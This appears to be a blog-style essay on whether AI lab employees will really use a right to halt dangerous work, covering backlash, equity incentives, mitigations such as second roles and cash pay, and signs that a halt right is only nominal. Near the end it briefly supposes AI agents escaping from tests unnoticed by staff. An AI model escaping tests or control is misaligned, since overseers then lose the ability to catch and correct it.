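
The calculations so far assume that employees who see a danger will act. If half of them keep quiet, the one-person rule misses 50 dangers in every 100, more than the two-person rule would miss if everyone spoke up. Workers in other industries often let unsafe work continue even when company policy allows them to stop it, and lab employees have some extra reasons to keep quiet.

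*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a sudden pause could provoke a backlash among employees as large as the one in 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and staff threatened to leave together. The people who make models more capable tend to have high status and long records at the company, so they can rally others. They can also join a rival and take their knowledge with them. A lab that expects this has a strong incentive never to pause, and a lab that pauses anyway may lose its best researchers to less careful competitors.

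The author admits knowing almost nothing about how the labs are run, and the argument concerns pauses of months rather than a day. Staff opinion also seems to have shifted. The Irish Times reported that, after Jacob Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". But the employee wrote this in a private group chat, and people who favour a pause in general may still be annoyed when a colleague stops one of their experiments the night before a deadline.

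Equity is another reason. On the earlier assumptions, the engineer has $6 million in equity, half of it unvested. If her company is worth $1 trillion, her share of a $7.1 million halt is about $42. But if the halt exposes a flaw that cuts the company's value by 1%, she loses $60,000, and so does every colleague with a similar holding. If it leads to a long pause and the value falls by a third, she loses $2 million. So equity hardly discourages small halts, but it gives her and her colleagues a reason to hope that a serious problem turns out to be minor.

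Companies could reduce these pressures before a halt happens. The post and the comments under it suggest:

- warning staff when a pause becomes likely, perhaps with an internal prediction market;
- giving each employee a second role to move to if their usual work stops;
- offering paid leave to people who are unhappy with a pause;
- paying more in cash and buying back shares, so that staff have less to lose.

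Second roles are probably more practical than they sound. Software companies often move people between teams, and staff who run servers can do much the same job whatever the servers are for. Paid leave would be expensive, but it would keep researchers from taking their skills to a rival.

Pay is more disputed. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that people who judge a company's risks have an extreme conflict of interest if they own its shares. The main objection is that an alarm is more convincing when the person who raises it stands to lose money, and that colleagues are more likely to respect evaluators who are paid like everyone else. That may be true, but equity could also lead evaluators to raise fewer alarms. It would be sensible to pay evaluators in cash and leave other employees' pay alone, since a lab could hardly replace the equity of 1,000 employees just because any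 of them might one day stop a test.

### How an outsider could tell

A company can publish an impressive right that nobody uses. Job applicants, investors and regulators could look for these signs:

| What to check | Working right | Nominal right |
|---|---|---|
| Record of halts | The company publishes the number, length and outcome, including mistakes | It says only that staff "can always speak up" |
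| Who uses it | Junior staff and contractors as well as safety researchers | Only executives or automatic monitors |
| People who were wrong | Most are still there a year later, and some have had promotions | They have left, or nobody will say |
| Reviews | Some halts end in repairs, others in a quick restart | Every review finds that work may restart |
| Planning | Schedules allow for a few lost days | Every launch date assumes that nothing will stop |
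| Practice | Staff rehearse halts, sometimes without notice | Nobody has tried the stop button on a real job |
| New employees | The company explains that a pause could reduce the value of their equity | The subject never comes up |

The last sign comes from *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, which suggests telling each new employee that the company plans to pause AI development one day and that their equity might then lose much of its value. Saying this is easy, so it is weaker evidence than a record of halts. But it would make it harder for staff to claim later that nobody had warned them.

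A year without halts at a large lab is suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how often employees are expected to halt work by mistake. If 1,000 employees each make one mistaken halt in 100 years, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000. If they each make one in 1,000 years, the chance is 37%, so one quiet year is very weak evidence, but the chance of three in a row is only 5%. An outsider should also compare the record with the company's incidents. If agents escaped from five tests and no employee stopped any of them, the right is probably nominal.

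Companies may refuse to publish such records because they reveal weaknesses. Evaluators who work inside a lab could read them in confidence, interview people who halted work and those who decided against it, and publish only the totals.
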